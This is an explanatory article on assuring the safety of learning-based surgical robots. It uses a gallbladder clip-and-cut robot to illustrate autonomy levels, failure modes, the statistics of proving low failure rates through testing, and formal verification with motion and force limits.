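# Safety assurance of learning-based surgical assistance systems

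## Surgical robots that learn, and what safety assurance means for them

A surgical assistance system is a machine or program that helps a surgeon during an operation. The best known is the da Vinci, a robot made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. It holds a camera and slender instruments that enter the body through small cuts in the skin. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) reports almost 7,000 installed worldwide and over ten million procedures. The da Vinci works by teleoperation, which means that the surgeon moves controls at a console and the robot reproduces the movements inside the patient. The robot can scale down hand movements and filter out tremor, but the surgeon decides on every cut.

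Developers have since added software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some of it recognises instruments or anatomy in the video, some steers the camera, and in experiments some moves the instruments that cut and sew. Safety assurance means establishing, with evidence that an outsider can check, whether a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long done this for medical devices by writing down what the device must do, building it, and testing it against that description. The first step is a problem for learned software because nobody can write a full description of what it must do.

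### Informing, assisting, acting

The most limited systems only give the surgeon information. For example, Medtronic's Instrument Exit Point alert for its Hugo surgical robot uses a mark on a separate monitor to show where an instrument was last visible before it left the camera's view. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the alert on 4 June 2026. According to the clearance documents (FDA, 2026), the software analyses about ten video frames a second and recognises three types of instrument. It controls no equipment and does not estimate where an instrument is once it is out of view. Although Medtronic (2026) advertises the underlying platform as "designed to continuously learn and evolve", the alert's algorithm is locked, so it does not change after release.

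Other robots leave the surgeon in charge of the instruments and automate something around them. *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Senhance, a robot for keyhole surgery that tracks the surgeon's eyes and moves the camera accordingly. Automation has reached the instruments too. SAGES, an American society of surgeons, lists powered staplers that sense how far they have compressed the tissue. A small change in software can turn a system that informs the surgeon into one that moves equipment, and the consequences can be large. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, a set of FDA slides by Agler (2026), shows the Medtronic alert alongside Maestro, a robot from the company Moon Surgical. Both recognise and track instruments in the camera picture. A recognition error in the Medtronic alert puts a mark in the wrong place, while the same error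 in Maestro can swing the camera away from the operation.

Safety assurance is hardest for robots that contain a learned policy, which is software trained on data to turn camera images and other sensor readings into robot movements. The policy's output determines how a tool moves inside the body. So far these systems are confined to the laboratory.

### How a robot learns from recorded operations

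Most learned policies for surgery come from imitation learning, also called learning from demonstration. *Artificial Intelligence in Surgery* (2020) presented it as a way for robots to learn tasks from surgeons' demonstrations, without laborious programming. The usual method then was to split a task into elementary motions and learn each one separately. Newer systems often train a single network to map images to movements.

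An operator first performs the task many times through a teleoperated robot while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements. Teleoperation is convenient because the operator's commands are already in the form the robot needs. The developers then pair each image with the movement that followed it. For gallbladder surgery, Kim, White and colleagues (*SRT-H*, 2025) trained their system on 17 hours of video of operations on animal cadavers, with captions for the individual steps, according to heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently*.

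Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, until its output resembles the recordings. Write oₜ for what the sensors recorded at moment t, aₜ for the movement the surgeon made, and π_θ for the policy with parameters θ. In its simplest form, training searches for the θ that makes the average error

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ‖π_θ(oₜ) − aₜ‖²

as small as possible over all N recorded moments. In use, the policy receives a fresh image, puts out a movement, receives the next image, and so on. Many policies put out several movements at a time. *SurgVIL* (2026), an attempt to draw on openly available surgical videos for training, used one such method, the Action Chunking Transformer, which predicts a sequence of future actions from what the camera shows, with an action horizon of 20 steps in the evaluation.

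The training formula has no term for a bile duct or for bleeding. It rewards resemblance to the demonstrations but doesn't represent why the surgeon moved as she did. A conventional safety rule, such as "if the force exceeds this value, stop", is a line of code that a reviewer can read and check against a requirement. A trained network is a very long list of numbers, and an engineer can't tell from reading them what the robot will do when the gallbladder is inflamed and the light is poor, so the network has to be tested by running it.

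Errors can also compound, because each movement changes the next image. A small error takes the instrument to a position slightly unlike those in the recordings, where the next prediction is likely to be a little worse. Skilled surgeons seldom get into bad positions, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. This difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. Scarce data make the problem worse. Surgical AI models have typically learned from dozens of cases, according to *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), and generalise poorly as a result. Some developers therefore start from a general robot-control model already trained by another group, as *SurgVIL* did with one called π₀. This may well help, but part of the robot's behaviour then comes from data unrelated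 to surgery.

### Levels of autonomy and the quarrel over them

Engineers and surgeons commonly grade surgical robots on a scale from 0 to 5, borrowed from self-driving cars, by how much of a task the robot decides and carries out itself. The level names below are from Nagy and Haidegger, and most of the descriptions and examples follow Khanna and colleagues.

| Level | Name | Division of work | Example |
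|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The surgeon does everything | Ordinary hand instruments |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The robot gives basic help under the surgeon's control | Teleoperation |
| 2 | Task-level autonomy | The robot takes over a limited function | Senhance's eye-guided camera |
| 3 | Supervised autonomy | The robot carries out a plan that the surgeon set, under supervision | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue |
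| 4 | High-level autonomy | The robot works nearly independently, with minimal supervision | Disputed |
| 5 | Full autonomy | No surgeon takes part | None in surgical use |

A single autonomy grade doesn't show which parts of a task the robot performs. IEC/TR 60601-4-1, a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, instead splits autonomy into four functions, each of which the human or the machine may perform: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. With the AquaBeam, the surgeon handles generating and selecting by defining the contour, angle and depth of the cut beforehand. The robot then makes the cut while the surgeon monitors it.

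A learned policy that goes straight from image to movement performs the first three functions in one pass, without giving a surgeon a list of options to approve. Designers can make room for review by dividing the work between two policies. Kim and colleagues use a high-level policy that plans the task and sends instructions in words to a low-level policy, which generates the movements. A person can read such an instruction before the robot acts on it, but cannot tell from "clip the duct" which duct the low-level policy will clip.

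Sources disagree about how far up the scale existing machines reach. *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) argues that level 4 has been in clinical use for years. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then cut a flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. In orthopaedics, the surgeon approves a plan and registers the anatomy (the system matches the plan's coordinates to the real bone), and the robot then mills out the cavity for the implant. The paper also places the cardiac pacemaker at level 5 "in all but name". Khanna and colleagues, relying on a review of FDA-cleared robots, report that no level 4 or level 5 surgical robot is in clinical use.

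The two papers hardly disagree about how any machine behaves, but one grades machines by whether the surgeon or the machine alters the tissue, and the other by how much the machine decides. The AquaBeam and the milling robot work in much the same way, carrying out a surgeon's plan under supervision, yet one paper gives the AquaBeam a 3 and the other gives the milling robot a 4. Most of this disagreement disappears when the machines are described by the four functions, because lasers and milling robots execute what a surgeon has generated and selected. Gumbs and colleagues are right that patients and regulators have already accepted machines that cut without a surgeon's hand on the tool, so autonomy itself cannot be the objection.

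But they also grant that this autonomy is "programmed rather than learned", which matters more for safety than the grade. A surgeon can inspect a fixed plan before the first cut. The remaining checks are whether the plan is right, whether the machine follows it, and whether the anatomy is still where the registration placed it, which is reasonable to expect of bone. A learned policy in soft tissue has no such plan, since each movement depends on the current image and the tissue shifts as the robot pulls on it. The good record of milling robots is therefore weak evidence for the safety of a robot that must interpret images as it operates.

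### The clip-and-cut example

Gallbladder removal, one of the most common operations, illustrates the risks. The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile. Bile drains from the liver to the gut through the main bile duct, and a narrow side branch, the cystic duct, connects the gallbladder to it. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon closes the cystic duct with small clips and cuts between them, does the same to the artery, and peels the sac off the liver. The surgeon must leave the main duct intact, but the two ducts look alike and lie close together, inflammation can stick them to each other, and pulling on the gallbladder can draw them into one line. Cutting the main duct is among the most serious mistakes in the operation because bile then leaks into the abdomen or backs up into the liver, and the patient may need major reconstructive surgery.

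Suppose a robot with a learned policy does the clipping and cutting while a surgeon watches. Kim and colleagues have tried something close to this on pig organs outside the body. The terms for discussing the robot's safety come from ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. *Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as open scissors beside the main bile duct. *Risk* combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The hazard is present in every gallbladder removal, whether a surgeon or a robot holds the scissors, so the safety argument has to be about risk.

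The *conditions of use* are the patients, anatomy, equipment and staff for which the safety claim is made. They define the population to which any probability in the claim applies. For Medtronic's alert, they include adult patients, the Hugo robot, white-light video of adequate quality and three named instruments. The clip-and-cut robot would need a longer list, including whether the claim covers an acutely inflamed gallbladder or a cystic duct that joins the main duct unusually low. Excluding such cases makes the claim easier to prove but the robot less useful. The *safety argument* is the structured written case, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for the stated use.

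### Where the robot touches people

The clip and the scissors touch the duct, so contact between tool and tissue is the obvious danger. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for collaborative robots, limits force and pressure when a robot touches a person, but the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, cautions that medical use requires other values because a surgical tool may press on exposed tissue rather than skin. *A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics* (2025) calls it imperative that a robot in physical contact with a patient be compliant, meaning that it yields when something pushes back. A clip, however, has to close firmly enough to keep the duct from leaking.

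Contact also occurs outside the camera's view. The instrument's shaft pivots where it passes through the body wall, and the robot moves the tip about a set point, the remote centre of motion, as *A surgical dataset from the da Vinci Research Kit for task* (2021) specifies for the research version of the da Vinci. If that point and the real opening in the body wall drift apart, the shaft levers against muscle and skin, but the camera doesn't show this because it faces the instrument tips. Outside the body, the robot's arms can strike the patient or the assistant at the bedside.

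In some systems, the surgeon and the robot control the same instrument. With Stryker's Mako, used in orthopaedics, the surgeon holds the instrument and the robot intervenes in the movement, for instance to keep it inside a planned region. The surgeon then feels both the tissue and the robot's guidance through the same handle. The Johner Institute warns that if these signals overlap, the surgeon can no longer tell whether resistance comes from the tissue or the robot.

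### Three ways to fail

The clip-and-cut robot can fail in very different ways, one of which is choosing the wrong duct. It may clip and cut the main bile duct with smooth movements and every force within its limit. A limit on force or speed would not detect this error, which lies entirely in how the software identified the structure. The surgeon may notice, but a cut takes only a moment. Agler's list of the risks that autonomy adds includes the machine executing an error before the user can interrupt it.

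The robot may also correctly identify the cystic duct but tear it by handling it too roughly. A camera shows force only indirectly, through the way tissue stretches and pales, and a policy trained on images and movements has little else from which to learn about force.

The remaining failure is a stop partway through a procedure that has been going well. The robot may have placed one clip and started on the next, or be halfway through cutting the duct, when a cable fault, an alarm or the surgeon pressing the stop button halts it. Stopping is the safe state for many machines, but here it can leave a duct leaking and an instrument clamped on tissue. The surgeon then has to carry on from a position she did not choose. This resumption of control by the clinician is called a takeover. A robot that stops whenever it is in doubt will avoid some wrong cuts but leave more cuts half-finished, so its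 developers have to show that the trade-off is worthwhile.

### Where development stands in late 2026

In commercial products, learned software mostly recognises things, and in a few it moves a camera. In the laboratory, learned policies clip, cut and sew on phantoms (artificial models of body parts) and on animal tissue. Laboratory work now also includes robots for open surgery. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested several policies on suture following, in which an assistant handles the thread while the surgeon sews, and concluded that this kind of collaborative help is feasible. Feasibility does not establish safety, and the paper's claim to be the first systematic evaluation of its kind suggests that the field is young.

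The US government is now funding work towards full autonomy in surgical robots. In August 2026 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) named the teams in its Autonomous Interventions and Robotics programme and committed up to $175.3 million over five years. The programme's main target is stroke. When a clot blocks a large vessel in the brain, a specialist can thread a catheter through the arteries and pull the clot out. But by ARPA-H's figures, only about 12% of the patients who need this treatment get it, and half of Americans live more than an hour from an advanced centre.

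Four teams are building robots for the task. Siemens Healthineers combines physics-based navigation with reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward. Philips uses imitation learning and a steerable catheter driven by fluid. Magnendo steers a guidewire with a magnet outside the body, and the University of California, San Diego is developing a soft robot that extends itself through the vessels. Stanford and Berkeley are working on much smaller devices that move through the body on their own. Kitware (2026), a software company, has up to $17.5 million of the money for a virtual testing platform where developers can test the stroke robots on a range of anatomies before clinical studies.

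The milestones require the teams to show autonomous capabilities on a benchtop or biological model after 24 months, and fully autonomous interventions in realistic models, animals or human cadavers after 60 months. No milestone involves living patients. Siemens Healthineers' robot is still under development and not for sale, according to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2026). The FDA's draft guidance of September 2026 on surgical robots does not cover autonomous systems, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*.

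The programme's purpose also makes safety harder to assure. In the clip-and-cut example, the surgeon standing by could have done the operation herself. ARPA-H wants stroke robots for hospitals that have no specialist able to do the procedure, so there may be nobody competent to take over from the robot.

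## Statistics: how many operations it takes to show that a failure is rare

Kim and colleagues' robot succeeded in all eight trials on pig gallbladders. An unbroken run of successes is the simplest evidence that a system is safe, and a short calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

Let p be the probability that the robot fails in one operation. If the operations are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out every value of p that would have given such a run less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

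p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 8 this comes to 31%, so eight flawless operations are compatible with a robot that fails almost one time in three. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives 13.9% for 20 trials and 5.8% for 50. For longer runs the bound is close to 3/n. Drug safety specialists call this the rule of three and, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, use it to put an upper limit on the rate of a side effect that no trial participant had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* restricts the rule to samples above 30.

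Solving the same equation for n gives the number of failure-free operations needed to show that the failure rate is below p: n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). To show a failure rate below 0.3%, the robot must complete 998 operations without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 1,580 operations. Even a robot with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a third of the claimed limit, has only a 37% chance of completing 998 operations without a failure.

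The "95% confidence" attached to such a result means that a robot whose failure rate exceeds the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the tested robot is safe, which would also depend on prior knowledge about that robot.

### The rate that surgeons achieve

A natural target is the rate at which surgeons injure the bile duct. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* reports a rate of 0.23% for laparoscopic operations (keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments) and 0.72% for robotic-assisted ones, in which the surgeon controls the instruments remotely. Kalata and colleagues (2023), as summarised in *Post-cholecystectomy Bile Duct Injury in Mexico*, found similar rates of 0.2% and 0.7% for major injuries that needed reconstruction, in just over a million American patients.

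The gap between the two techniques is about threefold in low-, medium- and high-risk patients, so the use of the robot on harder cases probably doesn't explain it. However, these data are observational, and surgeons' inexperience with the console could explain part of the gap.

The definition of an injury matters as much as the technique. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a review, reports major injuries separately from all injuries, and planned operations separately from emergencies. The table applies the zero-failure formula to both sets of figures.

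| Human benchmark | Injury rate | Failure-free operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Laparoscopic, all patients | 0.23% | 1,300 |
| Laparoscopic, low-risk patients | 0.15% | 2,000 |
| Laparoscopic, high-risk patients | 0.33% | 910 |
| Robotic-assisted, all patients | 0.72% | 415 |
| Major injuries, planned laparoscopic operations | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| All injuries, emergency laparoscopic operations | 0.8% | 373 |

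A developer who picks the benchmark can therefore change the amount of evidence required by a factor of eight. For a clip-and-cut robot, 0.23% is the fairer comparison, even though teleoperated surgery looks more similar, because a patient who declines the robot can have an ordinary laparoscopic operation. The benchmark also changes over time. *Validation of the new “Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification” system* cites an analysis of 307,788 cases by Pucher and colleagues, which found that the rate fell from 0.69% in 1994–1999 to 0.22% in 2010–2014.

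### Comparing a robot with surgeons

Because the human rate is itself uncertain and depends on the patients, the cleaner design is a trial that assigns patients at random to the robot or to a surgeon. Such a trial needs far more people. If p₁ and p₂ are the two injury rates, the number of patients in each arm is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (its power). Detecting a rise from 0.3% to 0.6% takes about 7,800 patients per arm, and the result depends on about 23 injuries in one arm and 47 in the other. Detecting a doubling of the laparoscopic rate of 0.23% takes about 10,200 patients per arm. Showing that the robot halves a 0.3% rate takes about 15,700 per arm, because the difference is smaller.

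A developer might settle for showing that the robot is not much worse than a surgeon. If both injure 0.3% of patients and the trial has to rule out an excess of 0.3 percentage points, it needs about 5,200 patients per arm. But a robot could pass such a trial even if its injury rate were nearly twice the surgeon's.

Laboratory comparisons have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Physical AI* calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy. Many robotics studies use far fewer. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that with 20 trials per policy, a policy that leads by 18 percentage points still has more than a one-in-ten chance of being the worse one.

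### How errors accumulate over a task

An operation is a sequence of steps, so a success rate that sounds high for one step can be poor for the whole operation. If a task has 17 steps, each succeeds 99% of the time, and any error spoils the task, the chance of completing it is 0.99¹⁷, or about 84%. For the whole task to fail in no more than 0.3% of operations, each step can fail at most about once in 5,700 attempts.

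Testing the steps separately therefore takes far more work than testing the whole task. Showing that a single step meets the stricter limit takes about 17,000 failure-free repetitions, and this must be done for each of the 17 steps, whereas testing the whole task takes 998 operations. The whole-task test also catches errors that arise between steps, such as a badly placed first clip that leaves no room for the second.

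The 84% figure is based on the assumptions that errors are independent and that the robot can't recover from them. A policy that detects a dropped clip and picks up another will succeed more often. So will one whose errors are concentrated in a few difficult patients, because several errors in the same operation count as only one failed operation. Step-by-step success rates therefore give only a rough estimate of the success rate for the whole operation.

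### Where testing runs out

Engineers had this argument about aircraft long before anyone proposed a surgical robot that learns. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight, which implies a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. If ten copies ran continuously, the first failure would take about 114,000 years to appear on average. With 10,000 copies, it would take 114 years.

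Testing remains impractical even if faults are repaired as they are found, because the common faults show up first, and each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli extrapolated that 23 faults would have to be removed before the software was good enough, and that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) state in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone who knows nothing else about a program and has watched it run for t hours without failure can give it only an even chance of running another t hours without failure.

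*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing that self-driving cars are no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or about twelve and a half years of continuous driving by 100 cars. Showing with 80% power that they are 20% better would take the same fleet 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Reported injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so the failure-free requirement for them drops to 3.9 million miles, or two months.

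The classical argument doesn't rule out proving a claim about bile-duct injury. For an operation lasting an hour or two, an injury rate of 0.23% falls in the range that Butler and Finelli call "low reliability". Gallbladder removal is also common enough that a robot in routine use could perform 1,300 operations. Littlewood and Strigini named robotic surgery as a case where a moderately dependable machine might reduce the risk, because the human activity it replaces is itself prone to failure.

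Collecting these operations beforehand is difficult. If they are performed on patients, the robot must go into use before the evidence meant to justify its use exists. If it injured patients at the teleoperated rate of 0.72%, 1,300 operations would harm about nine of them. Experiments on pig organs harm no patients, but someone then has to show that the results apply to people. For complications much rarer than duct injury, the number of operations needed soon becomes as impractical as the numbers for fatal crashes.

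Measuring more than success or failure can reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a case in which 18 trials scored by degree of progress showed a difference that took 80 trials to show when they were scored only as success or failure. A surgical test could record how close the scissors came to the main bile duct. This would help with clumsy movements, but much less with a robot that mistakes the main bile duct for the duct it is meant to cut, because that robot may have no near misses before it cuts the wrong one.

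### What the count takes for granted

All these calculations assume that operations are independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous session. Suppose a team runs the robot ten times on each of 100 gallbladder models and sees no failure. If failure depends mostly on the anatomy, the team has about 100 independent trials rather than 1,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% rather than 0.3%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes the same point about robots that must handle unfamiliar objects, for which the relevant sample size is the number of objects.

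The test cases must also be statistically representative of the operations in which surgeons will use the robot. Littlewood and Strigini make this a requirement, and they knew of no way to carry a reliability figure from one environment to another. If 100 of 1,000 flawless operations involved an acutely inflamed gallbladder, the upper bound on the failure rate for such patients is again 3%. If none did, the thousand operations give no bound for these patients, and the conditions of use should exclude them.

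Failures must also be detected to be counted. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thoroughly investigators looked whenever a report gives zero events. After a duct injury, bile leaks tend to appear early, but narrowing of the duct typically appears late. A count made when the patient leaves the operating theatre would miss the narrowing, and tests on organs outside the body cannot detect it at all.

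The last assumption is that the software stays the same. A repair may introduce a new fault worse than the old one, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, so the earlier count no longer clearly applies. Retraining a learned policy makes this worse, because it can change the robot's behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault. Restarting the count after each repair discards the failure along with the successes. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, recall an earlier result that it is more cautious to keep both and assume the repair changed nothing. In one of their examples, a program that would have needed 4,602 flawless runs needs 9,229 runs in total after a single failure. Regulators can approve some software changes in advance, but their approval doesn't determine how much of the old evidence still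 applies.

### Adding what was known before the test

The main reply to the pessimists is that developers already have evidence from design analyses, simulations and laboratory results, which Bayesian statistics can take into account. Before the test, the assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. These probabilities are called the prior, and the assessor updates them with the test results. When failures are rare or absent, however, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and few people can honestly specify a whole probability distribution for a robot's failure rate.

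Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor commits only to what the evidence supports, for instance "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.03%". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer. With the theorem that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved for self-driving cars, the confidence that the failure rate is below p after n operations without failure is at least

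θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

where θ is the prior confidence that the rate is no higher than ε. The worst case puts all the remaining doubt on a robot only just worse than p, since that is the bad robot most likely to survive the test.

For the clip-and-cut robot, with p = 0.3%, ε = 0.03% and a required confidence of 95%, an assessor with θ = 90% needs 277 flawless operations instead of 998. With θ = 50% the number is 1,089, and with θ = 10% it is about 1,900. The method reduces the number of operations needed only if the assessor starts out more than about 56% confident that the robot is ten times better than required. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars, which needed 69 million miles with a strong prior and 476 million with a weak one, compared with RAND's 275 million. With this method, no amount of testing can support a claim stricter than ε, because the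 assessor has offered no grounds for one.

Salako and Muhammad show that one observed failure can reduce the guaranteed probability of future success to zero, however many successes accompany it, when the prior divides the possible failure rates into only two ranges. Avoiding this requires a more detailed prior, which takes more evidence to justify. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when tests may be correlated and prior evidence is weak, a cautious assessor may even lose confidence as successes accumulate, because a long run of successes may reflect similar tests rather than a reliable system.

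Assessors can also use the method to calculate how much testing a software update needs. Suppose the old version has passed its 277 operations. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% certain, Zhao and colleagues' formula for two versions requires about 80 flawless operations, and at 80% certainty it requires about 730. The last figure is higher than 277 because the assessor has no direct grounds for 90% confidence in the new version, only a belief that it is probably no worse than the old one.

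The result then depends on whether the 90% confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing such confidence on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, and on the record of similar systems. For the clip-and-cut robot, a force limiter of this kind could support strong prior confidence that the robot won't tear the duct, but not that it has picked the right duct. There is also no long record of similar robots to draw on. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that in other industries, expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities have often turned out to be wrong.

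## Mathematical proof and enforced limits on motion and force

Even 998 flawless operations don't guarantee that the robot will perform safely in the next one. A formal proof can cover every case that a model of the robot allows. An engineer describes in equations and program steps how the tool moves, how quickly the computer reacts and what the surgeon can do at the handle. The engineer then specifies an unsafe event, such as the tool tip crossing a certain plane, and proves that it can't occur in the model. Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides (2013), in *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software*, call such a guarantee far more comprehensive than testing alone can give. The guarantee applies to the real robot only as far as the model matches the robot.

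A failed proof can also be useful because the attempt often produces a counterexample, a specific situation in which the bad event occurs.

### The skull-base robot

Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013), in *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, studied a robot for removing tumours at the base of the skull. The surgeon and the robot hold the same tool. The robot uses admittance control, which converts the measured force of the surgeon's hand into a velocity, so a harder push moves the tool faster. Before the operation, the surgeon marks out the permitted volume with flat planes. Each plane is a virtual fixture, a software boundary that the tool must not cross. The tool moves freely in the middle of the volume, slows within a distance D of a plane, and stops at the plane.

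In an early version, the robot slowed the tool in every direction near a plane, even when the surgeon was pulling away from it. The designers therefore wrote a new rule that reduces only the part of the velocity perpendicular to the plane:

v_new = v − (1 − d/D)(v · n)n

Here v is the velocity that the surgeon's push would produce, d is the distance to the plane, and n is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the plane to the safe side. The rule removes half of the tool's speed towards the plane halfway through the slow zone, and all of it at the plane.

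Kouskoulas and colleagues first proved that this kind of control is safe for a single plane if the robot responds instantly. But the real robot's computer works in cycles and can take up to 18.2 milliseconds to respond. A tool moving at 100 mm/s travels 1.8 mm in that time, so it could cross a thin slow zone before the robot reacts. The researchers redesigned the controller to predict the tool's path over the next cycle from its position, the surgeon's force and how fast that force is changing. Of the seven kinds of path the new controller distinguishes, four need no intervention. In the other three, it slows the tool just enough to keep it from crossing the plane.

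The predictive controller is provably safe for one plane, but there is a counterexample for several planes. The controller corrects for each plane in turn by pushing the tool away from it. If two planes meet at an acute angle, pushing the tool away from one also pushes it towards the other. In a 30-degree corner, every 1 mm/s of correction away from one plane adds 0.87 mm/s towards the other, and the tool can slip out through the edge where they meet. The robot's designers had noticed an irregularity at acute angles but didn't know whether it had any practical effect. Engineers had also tested the robot on a cadaver, but a test reveals such a fault only if someone happens to try the right corner with the right hand movement.

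The final design multiplies the tool's whole velocity by a factor between 0 and 1 instead of subtracting part of it. The tool then covers only a fraction of the same path, so a correction for one plane can't carry it across another. Kouskoulas and colleagues proved that, for any number of planes in any position, a tool that starts on the safe side of every plane stays there, whatever the surgeon does with the handle. The proof has 140 main cases and 156,024 steps, and a laptop checks it in 70 minutes.

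The model behind this theorem simplifies the robot by treating the tool tip as a point at an exactly known position and the variable scaling of hand force as a constant. It also assumes that the planes are in the right place. If the system's alignment of the plan with the patient's head is off by 2 mm, the robot will enforce every plane 2 mm from where it should be. Someone has to check for such errors, but Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-review on Human-centered Assurance in Robot-assisted Orthopedics and Neurosurgery*, find that researchers have given comparatively little thought to how surgeons can do so.

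Flat planes also fit poorly around complicated anatomy. *Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots* (2020) therefore builds the boundary from a three-dimensional mesh of the organ, taken from a CT scan before the operation or from ultrasound during it.

### Verifying a trained network

The skull-base controller is a program short enough to check case by case. A trained network has no such list of cases, so verification software instead calculates the range of outputs the network can produce from a given range of inputs.

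Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, applied formal verification to a simulated kidney operation in which a robot lifts fat away from a tumour. The network gives each possible movement a score, and the robot makes the movement with the highest score. For a given range of instrument positions, the software calculates the lowest and highest score each movement can get. If the highest possible score for a forbidden movement is below the lowest possible score for another, the robot will never make the forbidden movement within that range. If the scores overlap, the software splits the range of positions into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation for each.

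The policy trained with a penalty for leaving the safe workspace broke the safety rules in 3.07% of the input range on average, compared with 27.02% for a policy trained without the penalty. The two policies exposed the tumour about equally well. But the policy trained with the penalty still had a violation rate of 24.4% for the limit on the spine side, where a collision could do serious damage.

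Pore and colleagues describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of breaking a rule. This is true only if the robot isn't unusually likely to enter the unsafe part of the range. It rarely did in 1,000 simulated runs, but those runs are tests and don't prove the bound. The policy also takes the organs' positions as given. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Robotics* (2023), a review, points out that such policies depend heavily on accurate position data and cope poorly with patient movement.

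Two years later, members of the same group used verification to choose among policies for steering an endoscope through the colon. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) reduced each camera image to a 4 × 4 grid of brightness values, partly because verifying a policy on full images takes a great deal of computation. A bright edge means the wall is close, so they required that a policy never steer towards one. This gave four rules, one each for up, down, left and right.

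None of the 300 policies trained in the standard way obeyed all four rules, while three of the 300 trained with a limit on wall contact did. Both training methods had produced policies that reached the end of the colon in every simulated model, so a perfect test record was no sign that a policy obeyed the rules. In one counterexample, changing a single brightness value by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 turned a safe choice into an unsafe one. Even the three verified policies are safe only if brightness reliably indicates distance from the wall. Corsi and colleagues had not yet tested them on a real robot or with fluid and polyps in the colon.

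This method doesn't extend to the policies that now control robots for clipping and suturing in laboratories. A 640 × 480-pixel colour image contains over 900,000 numbers, compared with 16 in the colonoscopy grid. Their networks are also much larger. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that proofs based on reachability analysis work only for networks with hundreds of neurons, and that direct verification is intractable for motion planners with millions.

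Reachability analysis determines which states the robot could reach from a given set of starting states. The exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so the software computes a larger set that is certain to contain it. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early methods for neural networks often overestimated the set by a wide margin. Such an overestimate can make the proof fail, because the calculated set may overlap a forbidden zone that the robot would never enter.

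Recent work therefore tends to leave the large network unverified and prove properties of a small controller placed after it. In the 2025 paper on motion planners, this controller follows the network's plan. In surgical robotics, researchers have used filters that correct the policy's commands.

### Control barrier functions

The usual mathematical tool for such a filter is the control barrier function. In the simplest case, this is the distance h between the tool and the forbidden zone. The filter enforces the condition

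dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which the distance changes and α is a constant chosen by the designer. The closer the tool gets, the more slowly it may approach. With h = 2 mm and α = 5 per second, the fastest permitted approach is 10 mm/s. At 1 mm it is 5 mm/s, and at the boundary it is zero.

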